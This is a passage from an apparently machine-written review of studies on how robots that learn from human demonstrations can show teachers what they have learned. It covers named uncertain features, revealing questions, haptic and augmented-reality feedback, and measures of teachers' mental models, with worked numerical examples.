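Naming a feature changed how people taught, but mostly in ways other than increasing the mug's average distance from the named object. On the study's scale, where higher values mean greater distance, the average distance from the person was 0.412 with no guidance, 0.393 after a rollout and 0.418 when the robot named that feature. The corresponding averages for the laptop were 0.378, 0.360 and 0.380.

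The differences between people grew much more. When the robot asked about the person, the spread in participants' average distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as with no guidance, and the spread in the mug's tilt was almost twice as large. When it asked about the laptop, the spreads in tilt and in distance from the person roughly doubled. This is consistent with people taking less care over features the robot hadn't mentioned, as the weighting assumes, but in a group of 12 a few unusual teachers can greatly affect the spread.

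People also differed more on the feature the robot had named. For distance from the person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 with no guidance to 0.099. For distance from the laptop, it rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Merker and colleagues think people understood the request in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and went closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions, while others kept the mug as far away as they could.

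People learned from the request which weight was uncertain, but not whether the robot currently went too close or what distance it would choose. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the robot's intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

### When rollouts do help

The poor result for rollouts comes from a single path shown once per task, and every path depends on four weights. Other researchers have also found that people struggle to diagnose a failure by watching it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) showed 20 people robots that failed after something in the scene had changed, such as an object's colour, and asked what caused the failure. People identified the cause significantly more often after also seeing a counterfactual, a slightly altered scene in which the robot would have done what they wanted. They always saw the failure alone first,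 so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance to think about it.

Rollouts worked much better in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024). In this study, 26 people taught a robot to reach goals from anywhere on a grid, giving five demonstrations per round. After each round, one group watched five of the robot's runs, with successes and failures in roughly the same proportion as in its behaviour overall. Everyone in this group taught the robot to reach a goal from every square. In the other group, four people still hadn't managed this after the maximum of ten rounds, although they could see an overall performance score.

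The people who watched the runs also understood the robot better. After the first round, they correctly predicted an average of 3.3 out of five destinations, compared with 1.9 in the other group. After the last round, the averages were 4.8 and 3.9. (These figures leave out six people because of a data-processing error.) But those who watched the runs didn't report a better understanding of what the robot had learned or lower mental demand than the other group.

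The task may explain much of the contrast with the cup study. On Gu and colleagues' grid, each square was a separate feature with its own weight. A run that failed from the left side showed the teacher roughly where the missing weights were, so the obvious response was to demonstrate from there. The rollouts on five fixed plants that helped teachers in Sena and Howard's study also showed where the robot failed. When the arm carries a mug too close to a laptop, the teacher can see where the problem is but still has to work out which of the four weights caused it. Merker and colleagues did not test whether a well-chosen set of rollouts would have made the cause clear.

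### Workload and preference

Naming the feature did not make teaching significantly easier. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, people rated the named-feature condition 25.6 on average, compared with 28.1 for no guidance and 28.3 for the rollout. Demonstrations took about as long in all three conditions. Merker and colleagues point out that people moved the same arm through the same task the same number of times, so naming the feature could reduce only mental effort. They expect it to reduce the work by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, which the study couldn't show because everyone gave three.

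Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred the rollout used it as a starting path that they could correct, which the name of a feature did not give them. One said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", and another found it easier to spot flaws after seeing the path the robot rated best. However, the rollout often failed to show them which feature was wrong.

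People who preferred the named feature liked having only one thing to concentrate on. One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant they had to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction.

### Naming a feature when the robot offers a choice

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers replaced the new demonstrations with a choice between two simulated motions. They separately varied whether the robot told people which feature to focus on and whether it corrected its own belief before asking. A robot that corrected its belief kept what it had learned about the well-taught features but discarded what it had learned about the neglected one.

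Twelve people answered ten questions in each of two tasks under all four combinations of the robot correcting its belief or not and naming the feature or not. Correcting the belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward. They helped about equally on their own, and using both helped more than their separate effects would predict. Correcting the belief helped even when the robot told people nothing about its uncertainty, so a robot can benefit from its own diagnosis without improving the teacher's understanding of the robot.

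It is still hard to tell how much of the benefit of naming the feature came from people giving better answers, because the robot also interpreted their answers differently. When it named a feature, its learning rule assumed that people judged the two motions by that feature alone.

Naming the feature reduced workload this time. Average workload was 17.2 and 17.6 in the two versions that named a feature, and 24.7 and 25.1 in the two that didn't. People only had to compare two motions, so knowing what to look for removed a larger part of the work. Even so, they showed no significant preference for any of the four versions. One person wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

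That uncertainty reflects a limitation of the method. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that corrected its belief and named the feature did best after a few questions and then got worse. It kept increasing the weight on the named feature, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights shrank. The answers showed that distance from the laptop mattered, but not how much compared with keeping the cup upright.

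### Conditions that favoured the named feature

In both user studies, the robot always named the right feature, because the researchers wanted to know whether a correct explanation helps people. The participants didn't provide the initial demonstrations, and neither study tested whether the robot could detect what they had neglected.

The researchers told everyone the four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition, so people knew that the robot should stay away from the laptop even when it hadn't mentioned this. At home, a teacher might forget the laptop, and having the robot name it could help more than it did in the study.

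A teacher at home might not care about the laptop. One of the method's main purposes is to distinguish indifference from neglect, but the user study ruled out indifference by giving everyone the same objectives. A teacher who doesn't care might still steer around the laptop because the robot asked them to focus on it, and the robot would then learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

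The request told people both what the robot was unsure about and what to demonstrate, so they could follow it without changing their beliefs about what the robot had learned. The study did not measure those beliefs.

### When the robot names the wrong feature

Suppose height and distance from the laptop both matter, and the robot starts at 50% for each. In three demonstrations, the teacher always keeps the cup low but goes around the laptop only once. As in the earlier example, each demonstration changes the odds by a factor of 4.5, and the low β is zero for simplicity. The teacher then handles the named feature correctly in three more demonstrations.

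| What the robot does | Belief that height matters | Belief that the laptop matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from the first three demonstrations | 99% | 18% |
| Then asks about the laptop | 99% | 99% |
| Asks about height instead | 99% | 18% |

If the robot wrongly decides that the teacher neglected height, it discards good evidence, and its belief about height drops back to 50%. The three new demonstrations then only restore what it had already learned. It also keeps trusting the first demonstrations as evidence about the laptop, so it takes the two careless paths to mean that the laptop doesn't matter.

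Even an attentive teacher can't easily repair this. If the teacher keeps the cup low and also goes around the laptop in all three new demonstrations, the robot ignores the detours because it assumes the teacher was thinking only about height. An ordinary learner that counted all six demonstrations equally would raise its belief about the laptop from 18% to 95%. If β were low but above zero, the robot would learn something from the detours, but less than the ordinary learner.

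In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected started with a worse reward estimate than a robot that knew which features were really neglected. It then needed people's answers to replace the information it had thrown away.

The simulations don't cover how naming a feature affects what a person believes. A teacher who hears that the robot is unsure about height may reasonably assume that it has already learned to avoid the laptop. The teacher then has less reason to correct how the robot moves around the laptop than if the robot had said nothing.

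## Questions, touch and augmented reality that reveal the reward estimate

A teacher can also learn about a robot from the questions it asks. If the robot asks which of two heights is better for carrying a cup, the teacher can infer that it is unsure about height, even if it never names the feature. These inferences can be wrong, so researchers have looked for questions and displays that lead teachers to more accurate ones.

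### Gestures that people did not recognise as questions

In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had people teach Simon, a robot with arms and an expressive head, to recognise figures made of two paper shapes. A snowman, for instance, was a small circle above a large one. The 24 shapes allowed 552 arrangements. Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples so far, and after each example it looked for an arrangement that those rules disagreed on most.

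Simon could not speak. It asked about an arrangement by pointing at the shape it wanted to replace, looking at a group of other shapes on the table, and lighting up its ears in the colour it wanted. When the teacher tested Simon, it shrugged if it was unsure. In the comparison condition, it neither asked nor shrugged.

Seven people taught the version that asked, but only two recognised the gestures as questions, one of them not until the third of the four figures. Other interpretations included that Simon's ears turned red because it was angry.

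| Group | People | Accuracy of the learned rules | Teaching time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.8% | 20.3 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 79.5% | 24.6 minutes |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 70.8% | 31.9 minutes |

Examples from people who misread the questions taught Simon nothing new 29.7% of the time, compared with 15.6% for people who saw no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that these teachers stopped keeping track of their examples because Simon seemed to be doing it. When Simon shrugged, they added examples almost at random and often repeated earlier ones. This was a nine-person pilot with no statistically significant results. The two people who understood Simon may also have been better teachers to begin with, and Huang and colleagues' study of gaze had the same problem.

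Chao and colleagues also asked people how much of each figure Simon had learned. The one person who answered all of Simon's questions was confident, correctly, that it had learned everything perfectly. The others' estimates did not correlate with what Simon had learned, and some people estimated 50% when Simon had learned perfectly.

The two people who understood Simon's questions did not fully trust them. One had answered every question, but when Simon stopped asking, he became sceptical and tested the robot repeatedly. He also gave examples that Simon hadn't requested, and 12.2% of his examples taught it nothing. The other thought that Simon's method of changing one shape at a time was inefficient, and sometimes wanted to "disobey" it.

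### Choosing a question that informs both sides

A robot can also show the teacher two motions and ask which is better. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out that the most informative question for the robot can mislead the teacher. In their example, a robot knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that leaves them in the wrong place. The teacher sees the second path and concludes that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

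A better question for both the robot and the teacher compares a path that stays low with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. The robot still learns about height from the answer, and the teacher can see that both paths end in the right place.

To find such questions, the robot needs a short description of what it has learned. It draws sets of weights from its belief, works out the best path for each, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature across those paths. Together these form the description, z = (μ, σ). A robot that knows how to stack but is unsure about height has a small σ for stacking and a large one for height.

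The robot also needs a model of how the teacher interprets a question. Habibian and colleagues assume that teachers expect the paths in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the paths in the question. The teacher in this model combines the last k questions by Bayes' rule into a belief b_H about z. The robot then asks the question with the highest value of

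I(θ; answer | question) + λ · b_H(z)

The first term is the amount of information about the weights that the robot expects to gain from the answer. The second is the probability that the teacher, after seeing the question, assigns to the correct description of the robot. The robot considers only its own learning when λ = 0 and only the teacher's understanding when λ is very large.

In an invented version of the dishes example, the robot's average path has a stacking error of 0 and a height of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0 and 0.3. The teacher is evenly split between this correct description and a wrong one in which the robot is also unsure about stacking, with a mean error of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The misleading question shows one path at height 0.2 with no stacking error and another at height 0.8 with an error of 0.6. The means and standard deviations of these two paths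 match the wrong description exactly, and their squared distance from the correct one is 0.18. One such question lowers the teacher's belief in the correct description from 50% to about 46%, and three lower it to 37%. If both paths instead stack correctly and differ only in height, three questions raise it to 63%.

If a teacher answers consistently, each answer eventually adds less information as the robot learns. The first term then shrinks towards zero, and the robot increasingly chooses questions for what they reveal about its reward estimate. By then σ is small, and the paths in a revealing question closely resemble each other and what the robot would do on its own.

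In simulations with 100 teachers, robots that used both terms learned about as quickly as robots that used only the information term. The simulated teachers learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only for information than from random questions. These teachers interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the advantage had to be tested separately with real people.

### Whether people understood the questions and knew when to stop

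Habibian and colleagues first showed 50 people online several sets of three questions that a robot arm had chosen only to reveal what it knew. The robot always knew whether to finish above a bowl, but was unsure either about its height alone or about both its height and its distance from a ball. People rated its knowledge of each feature and correctly distinguished what it had learned from what it had not. They did not teach the robot, and the survey did not compare these questions with ordinary ones.

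Two studies compared the approaches on a real robot arm. In one, ten people answered eight questions in each of three tasks, once with a robot that chose questions only for information and once with a robot that used both terms. They found the second robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on particular parts of the task. Their judgements of how well the learned behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly between the two robots.

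The other study, with ten new people, tested whether understanding the robot helped them. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After 12 questions chosen only for information, people were unsure about all three features. After 12 questions chosen with both terms, they recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and position but not the cup.

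In a dish-stacking task, people could stop answering questions whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone, which it typically was after two to four answers. People never felt confident enough to stop when the questions were purely informative, so they answered all 12. They stopped after about six when the questions used both terms, which reduced the number of unnecessary answers from roughly eight to ten to roughly two to four.

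This is unusually direct evidence that revealing what a robot has learned can prevent redundant input. But the robot chose every question, so the study can't show whether these teachers would have picked better corrections themselves. The robot also did learn to stack the dishes, so the experiment did not test whether people would stop too early with a robot that had settled on something slightly wrong. They might, because a teacher may stop once the robot's questions show two similar, sensible paths and both look good.

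Some people were unsure how to answer when one path had the right height and the other stacked correctly. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose based on the feature that mattered more. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when its purpose is to reveal the robot's uncertainty, but should vary only one when its purpose is to get an answer. In a further online survey of 50 people, questions that varied two features at once revealed the robot's uncertainty about as well as those that varied one.

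### Feeling where the robot is unsure

A person guiding a robot's arm already has their hands on it, so the robot can use the arm to signal to them by touch. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) wrapped an arm in a haptic display (one that people read by touch) made of plastic pouches that inflate when the robot is unsure and deflate when it is confident. In a separate test, people could feel pressure differences of about 11%, although they had no time limit.

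Ten people used the display to teach a robot three tidying tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a ball in a basket. The robot copied movements and had no reward weights. The researchers trained it on expert demonstrations with either the beginning or the end cut off, so they knew exactly which part was missing. Each person guided the arm through the whole task to find where the robot was unsure, then demonstrated only that part.

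People did this with the display wrapped around the arm, the same display lying on the table, or a percentage on a computer screen. All three gave the same information, so the experiment compared ways of delivering it. There was no condition in which the robot revealed nothing.

With the wrapped display, people gave shorter second demonstrations than with either alternative, and these demonstrations reduced the robot's uncertainty more. They also overlapped more with the missing part than demonstrations given with the display on the table. The overlap was not significantly greater than with the screen (p = 0.287), so people using the screen may have identified the right part about equally well but still taught the robot less.

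*Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), which first reported this experiment, suggests that people kept pausing to look at the screen and that the robot recorded these pauses as part of the demonstration. A correction can therefore address the right part of the task but be less useful because the teacher was reading a display while giving it.

People's expectations may also have affected how they used the signal. Some assumed the robot would always know how to start, and one asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" A teacher with this belief may discount an accurate signal during the first seconds of the task.

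### Feeling which feature needs attention

A single pressure can show when the robot is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. In a second teaching experiment, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues therefore used three pressures, one for each feature of a mock welding task: distance from the table's edge, height above the table, and the angle of the tool. The robot asked the teacher to concentrate on a different feature during each third of the motion, in random order.

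Twelve people taught the task with three kinds of feedback. The first gave each feature its own place on the arm, so a swollen pouch near the base always meant the same feature. The second put three narrow rings side by side at every place, so people could feel all three signals wherever they held the arm. The third showed three percentages on a screen.

| Feedback | Teaching time | Improvement in the demonstration |
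| --- | --- | --- |
| Rings together at each place | shorter than with the screen | about the same as with the screen |
| One feature at each place | not significantly different from the rings together | lower than with the rings together |
| Screen | longer than with the rings together | about the same as with the rings together |

Signals in separate places were less useful than adjacent ones when people also had to guide an arm. People had to keep moving their hands to check all three features. In an earlier test without any teaching, ten people had identified separated signals slightly more accurately than adjacent ones (96.3% against 92.7%), though they took about three seconds longer.

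Improvement here means how much closer a demonstration came to the ideal feature totals than the person's initial demonstration, which they gave without feedback. Because the initial demonstration always came first, practice may account for some of the gain. People also could not know in advance which feature the robot would ask for in each third of the motion, so feedback gave them a new instruction, which they could follow without forming any belief about what the robot had learned. The comparisons between the three kinds of feedback are more reliable because the researchers varied their order.

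### Showing likely goals and calling for help

A teacher who is busy with something else may not be watching or touching the robot. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, studied people who steered a robot arm with a joystick while playing a game on a screen. The robot had a list of possible goals, such as different places on a shelf for a cup. It used the Boltzmann model to update its belief about the person's goal and helped steer the arm towards the likely ones.

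An augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real scene, showed a path to each possible goal. Paths to unlikely goals were transparent, and a path turned from grey to bright orange as the robot became more confident in that path's goal. The person also wore a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed help. The pattern of squeezes and vibrations suggested which way to push the joystick.

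The robot called for help when the following quantity exceeded a threshold:

C(s) = Σ b(g) [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

Here b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, and a_r is the action the robot would take by itself. Q_g is the negative squared distance from the goal after the action. C is therefore the loss the robot expects from acting without knowing the goal.

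Suppose two shelves are 40 centimetres apart, one above the other, and the robot assigns them equal probability. It heads for the midpoint in steps of 10 centimetres. When it is 100 centimetres away, C is about 40, because the best actions for the two shelves are nearly the same. At 10 centimetres, C is about 247, and the robot has to choose between the shelves. With a threshold of 100, the wristband would vibrate only when the arm came close to the shelves.

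But C depends on the robot's belief, so it can stay low when the robot is confidently wrong. If the robot at 10 centimetres assigns 95% probability to the upper shelf and the person wants the lower one, C is only about 35, and the wristband stays still. The headset would show an orange path to the wrong shelf, but the person would have to be looking to see it.

Ten people tried four kinds of feedback: the headset, the wristband, both together, and a screen that showed the robot's beliefs and printed a message when it needed help. In one of the four tasks, the robot became confused halfway through and needed more teaching.

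Mullen and colleagues expected the headset to reduce the time people spent steering, because they would see when the robot had understood. Overall, the headset did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93). People scored higher in the game when they wore the wristband, with or without the headset, probably because they spent less time checking the robot. Only the headset and wristband together reduced steering time compared with all the alternatives.

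The combination also gave the highest teaching efficiency, which Mullen and colleagues define as the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by the steering time. This score can rise even if the robot learns less. A final belief of 0.9 after ten seconds scores 0.09, while 0.8 after five seconds scores 0.16. The result shows that people taught more per second of steering, but not that the robot ended up with a better estimate. The study also did not directly measure whether people corrected the right part of the motion.

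Some people found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened its results. Mullen and colleagues suggest that the wristband might work as well with a well-placed screen as with the headset.

### The survey's conclusions and its case study

The review by Habibian and colleagues concludes that revealing what a robot has learned can improve teaching by helping people focus on what it still has wrong. Different signals help with different decisions; for example, the wristband shows people when to step in, while highlighted regions on a screen show them where to demonstrate. The review also finds that adding channels does not always improve teaching, because badly combined signals can confuse people and reduce their trust.

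The review ends with a case study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a simple chair. The robot initially didn't know where to pick up the legs or how to attach them to the base, and people corrected it by physically moving the arm. The robot used its own motion, immersive visual displays, and a combination of sensory channels to show people what it had learned. Habibian and colleagues report that this feedback improved the interaction for both the person and the robot.

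Habibian and colleagues are more cautious about what teachers understand. In most of the studies they review, researchers infer the teacher's mental model from performance or post-session questionnaires, and Habibian and colleagues consider it unclear when, if ever, a teacher and a robot reach a shared understanding. They also point to a conflict between learning quickly and being understood, because a robot that needs fewer answers gives its teacher fewer chances to observe it.

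### Showing the weights or their consequences

The most literal way to reveal a reward estimate is to display its weights. However, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that people may struggle to work out a robot's behaviour from numbers, especially when there are many features or they are hard to define. It cites evidence that people understand a robot better when they see demonstrations along with the numbers.

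Demonstrations chosen for this purpose can narrow down a weight. Suppose a delivery robot penalizes crossing a patch of mud as much as walking six extra steps. If it walks four steps further to avoid the mud, an observer can infer that the penalty is more than four steps. If it then crosses a similar patch where the way around is eight steps longer, the penalty must be below eight. To make either inference, the observer has to think of the route the robot did not take. Someone who doesn't notice the shorter route through the mud learns almost nothing from the first demonstration.

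In Gu and colleagues' grid study, the teachers who watched the robot's runs did not have to infer this kind of trade-off. Other researchers have used bar charts to show people the parts of a reward. But in 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* found no experiment that compared a broad set of explanation techniques across several tasks.

Language can point to a weight without giving its value, as in the 2026 study by Merker and colleagues.

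### What each channel discloses and demands

| Channel | What it discloses | What the teacher has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon's gestures | an example the robot wants | work out what pointing, gaze and ear colour mean |
| Revealing questions | the robot's likely behaviour and which features vary | compare paths and remember the last few questions |
| One pressure on the arm | uncertainty at this moment in the motion | notice the pressure while guiding the arm |
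| Three pressures on the arm | which feature to emphasise now | tell the pressures apart and recall what each means |
| Augmented reality | the likely goals and the paths to them | wear a headset and look at the robot |
| Wristband | when the robot needs help, and a useful direction | interrupt another activity |
| Displayed weights | the reward estimate itself | work out how the robot will behave |

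Signals that require little attention usually convey little information. A teacher can notice a signal from a wristband while looking elsewhere, but it can't show which goals the robot is considering. A set of weights conveys the whole estimate, but the teacher has to work out what the weights mean. In the experiments by Alvarez Valdivia and Mullen, the successful designs gave people information they could use without interrupting what they were doing.

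The difference between showing uncertainty and showing expected behaviour matters most when the robot is confident but wrong. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm is confident that laptops don't matter. A display that inflates with uncertainty stays flat as the cup passes over the keyboard, and a teacher who takes a flat display to mean that the robot has learned the task will not correct it. The teacher can see the mistake if the robot shows its planned path or asks the teacher to choose between two paths that both cross the laptop.

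## Teachers who are wrong about how or when the robot learns

Suppose a display on the coffee-carrying arm shows every weight, and the teacher reads them correctly. The weight on distance from the laptop is 0 and should be 0.5. To fix it, the teacher still has to predict how a push will change the weight, which depends on how and when the arm learns from pushes.

In this example with invented numbers, each push away from the laptop raises the path's total for that feature by 0.5, and the step size is 1, so one push brings the weight from 0 to the correct value of 0.5. If the arm updates at once, its next run goes around the laptop and the teacher stops. If it learns only overnight, like the arm in the first section, it crosses the laptop on the next three runs too, and a teacher who expects immediate learning pushes it each time. Overnight, the arm adds up all four pushes and sets the weight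 to 2, four times the correct value. The next morning it may carry the cup close to a person to avoid the laptop. The display makes this mistake more likely because it still shows 0 after the first push, which the teacher takes as proof that the push failed.

### Inputs that don't teach what the teacher means

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people how they would help a robot that was learning by trial and error. Each person watched six videos, three of a cleaning robot on a grid and three of a robot arm pushing a box of medication towards a patient. Their 204 answers included praise, corrections, demonstrations, information, and deliberately leaving the robot alone.

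Many of these inputs would have been useless to the robots in the videos, which learned only from numerical rewards. One person wanted to provide a map of the dirt and the furniture, but the cleaning robot had no way to take in a map. Another wanted to give the robot a goal, although the rewards already defined one. People were asked how they would like to help, so their answers show what they are inclined to offer when nobody tells them what a robot can use, but not that they expected the robots to understand it.

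Even feedback that the robot accepts can teach it something the teacher didn't intend. Someone suggested giving positive feedback when the cleaning robot turned towards the mess. A person would take this as encouragement to clean it, but a robot that maximises reward may learn to turn away and back again to get more positive feedback. If each turn earned 0.2 (an invented figure), six turns would earn more than the single reward of 1 for cleaning the mess. Hilpert and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers used feedback this way, to communicate what they wanted.

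### Comparing what the teacher meant with what the robot learned

One way to detect such misunderstandings is to ask teachers what they meant to teach and compare their answers with what the robot learned. Richter and colleagues quantify this comparison with the Mental Model Mismatch score. Teachers describe their intentions in ordinary language, and a large language model analyses the descriptions so that the system can give feedback on them.

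The published formula doesn't reproduce one of the three worked examples that accompany it, giving 0 where the text states 0.5. The following version is simpler than theirs but shows the idea:

mismatch = 1 − (intended lessons the robot learned / all intended lessons)

Suppose a teacher guides the robot's arm around the laptop and explains that it should keep the cup upright and stay away from the laptop. If the robot learns only to keep the cup upright, it has learned one of the two intended lessons, so the mismatch is 0.5. Feedback based on intention can show the teacher that the robot didn't learn to avoid the laptop. Feedback on performance shows how well the robot did, so the teacher has to work out which lesson it missed.

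Richter and colleagues tested this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game, in three groups of 50. These are the average scores for teaching, where higher is better and the maximum appears to be about 13:

| Feedback | Mean teaching score |
| --- | --- |
| Based on the teacher's intention | 10.52 |
| Based on the robot's performance | 9.54 |
| None | 8.88 |

The difference between the first two groups matters most because it tests whether information about intentions adds anything to information about performance. It was 0.98 points (t(98) = 1.66). Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, while a two-sided test would give about 0.10. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 2.2 points, so feedback on intentions may have been much better than feedback on performance or no better at all. The result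 would also not be statistically significant after a correction for comparing three groups.

The evidence that feedback on intentions is better than no feedback is probably stronger. The difference was 1.64 points, which would give a t-value of about 2.8 if scores in the group without feedback varied about as much as in the other two groups.

Richter and colleagues designed the score to reduce mismatches as well as measure them, but people who received feedback on their intentions did not report understanding the robot better. They may have followed the feedback without learning anything general about how the robot learned, or they may have understood more than they realised. *Dynamics of mental models* (2025), which followed people's understanding of an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks, found a notable mismatch between how well they understood it and how well they thought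 they did. Having teachers predict what the robot will learn from a new example would test their understanding better than relying on their own reports.

The mismatch score doesn't require the teacher to predict what the robot will learn. A teacher might say, "I want it to avoid the laptop, but I doubt one push will be enough." If the robot doesn't learn to avoid the laptop, the result doesn't match the teacher's intention, even though the teacher's mental model was correct. Huang and colleagues' discrepancy, which compares the robot's performance with the teacher's rating of it, would count this teacher as accurate.

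Agreement doesn't show that the lesson was right, either. If a teacher wrongly thinks that the cup should travel high above the table, and the robot learns that, the mismatch is zero. The score also depends on teachers stating their intentions. A teacher who steers around the laptop out of habit may never mention it, and the comparison then leaves out a lesson they would have wanted the robot to learn.

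### Seeing how far a lesson will carry

A teacher may know what a robot has learned in one setting and still be wrong about what it will do in another. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows teachers how a skill will carry over to new settings. Their robot arm had no reward weights. It learned each skill by copying the movements in a single demonstration and adapting them to new starting and end points.

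Suppose someone teaches the arm to go to a bucket of sand and stops it five inches above the bucket. If they tell the system that the skill relates to the bucket, the arm will stop five inches above the bucket wherever the bucket is. If they don't, the arm will return to the same point in space even after the bucket has moved. Both versions look identical until the bucket moves, so a teacher who assumes the robot has learned to go to the bucket sees no reason to correct it.

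The interface helped teachers in two main ways. Before they taught anything, a language model checked how they had divided the task into skills. During teaching, an augmented-reality headset showed an animated copy of the robot performing the skill they had taught, with up to four objects at once. A teacher who had taught the arm to scoop sand could watch the copy try the same movement on lime and manure.

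Forty-eight people, in four groups of 12, taught the arm to mix potting soil and set a table. Everyone could replay skills on the real robot. Moorman and colleagues then counted the share of steps that the arm completed, including steps in tasks and layouts that people had not known about while teaching:

| Help in addition to replay | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | New layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
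| Headset and language model | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Headset | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Language model | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| None | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Across all tasks, people with both kinds of help taught the robot significantly better than each of the other groups. People with only one kind did not do significantly better than those with only replay. People with both also taught for longer than those with only the headset or only replay, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work on the skills that the feedback encouraged.

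The language model also commented on individual demonstrations, using pictures of the scene and a plot of the arm's path. These comments didn't help, and the model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. Moorman and colleagues left the comments out of their final design, but the most successful group had received them, so the experiment did not test the final design by itself.

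The study also measured how well people predicted the robot's performance. Moorman and colleagues converted people's ratings of statements such as "The robot will succeed" into a prediction between 0 and 1. The gap between prediction and performance was significantly smaller for people with both the headset and the language model than for people with only replay (p = 0.011), but not significantly smaller than for people with just one of the two. The improvement appeared in the new tasks and layouts, where teachers had to judge how far a skill would generalize, and was not significant for the tasks they already knew.

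A smaller gap between a teacher's prediction and the robot's performance doesn't necessarily mean the teacher has a better mental model, because the gap also shrinks when an optimistic teacher's robot improves. Someone who predicts, with or without help, that the robot will complete 0.8 of the steps is wrong by 0.61 if it completes 0.19 of them, but only by 0.24 if it completes 0.56. The researchers used only the size of the gap, not its direction, so the results don't show whether people had become less optimistic or their robots had improved.

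### Learning that doesn't show

Teachers can also misjudge whether a robot is learning at all. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that people explained robots' trial-and-error learning in human terms, as something like deliberate thought. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reanalysed 816 statements from that research in *Grounding Insight* and found that observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness, overlooked gradual improvement, and treated visible success as the sign of learning. One observer wrote that the robot was "not learning here at all". Another thought it had gained knowledge and then lost it when it made a new mistake.

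A teacher can easily miss that a robot is learning, because a success may take many runs to affect the robot's first steps. In the simulations for *Grounding Insight*, a cleaning robot keeps a value for every action in every situation, and each experience moves the value a tenth of the way towards what the robot found. Suppose all values start at 0. When the robot first reaches the exit, which is worth 1, the value of its last step rises to 0.1. If it takes the same route again, the value of the step before that rises by only about 0.01. Each run affects one step further back, so on a ten-step route the first step's value doesn't change until the tenth run. Until then, the robot chooses its first step as if it had never found the exit, and a teacher may decide that the lesson failed and start teaching something else.

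Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called Insight that would reveal this hidden learning:

Insight = average of |δ| over the last N steps

where δ is the difference between the value the robot expected and the value it found after taking a step. They used the last five steps. In the simulations, Insight peaked before the robot began to collect visibly more reward, and it continued at a lower level after the robot had settled on a route. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a teacher could use it to decide when to step in: if the signal has faded and the behaviour is right, more teaching is of little use, but if the behaviour is still wrong, the robot needs help.

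Teachers have not yet been shown the signal. It also measures how wrong the robot's expectations were, which is not quite the same as how much the robot learned. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, so a robot with its learning switched off would still produce a strong signal at every surprise. The signal is reliable only while the robot is updating its values.

### Effort spent on a robot that isn't learning

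*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) describes how people taught a humanoid robot that appeared attentive but learned nothing. Participants with almost no experience of robots showed it eight everyday actions. The movement mattered in four of these, such as wiping a window, while only the end position mattered in the rest, such as hanging up a phone. The analysis covers 58 people, each of whom saw one kind of gaze from the robot.

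| Robot's gaze | Length of first demonstration | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the object or looked ahead to where it would go | 8.98 seconds | 0.24 metres per second |
| Moved at random between relevant places | 8.89 seconds | 0.28 metres per second |
| Stayed fixed | 6.74 seconds | 0.32 metres per second |

People took a third longer over a demonstration when the robot's gaze was attentive than when it was fixed, and they moved significantly more slowly. Slower demonstrations might help a robot that was learning, since adults also slow down when they show things to infants. This robot stored nothing for later, so the extra care had no lasting effect.

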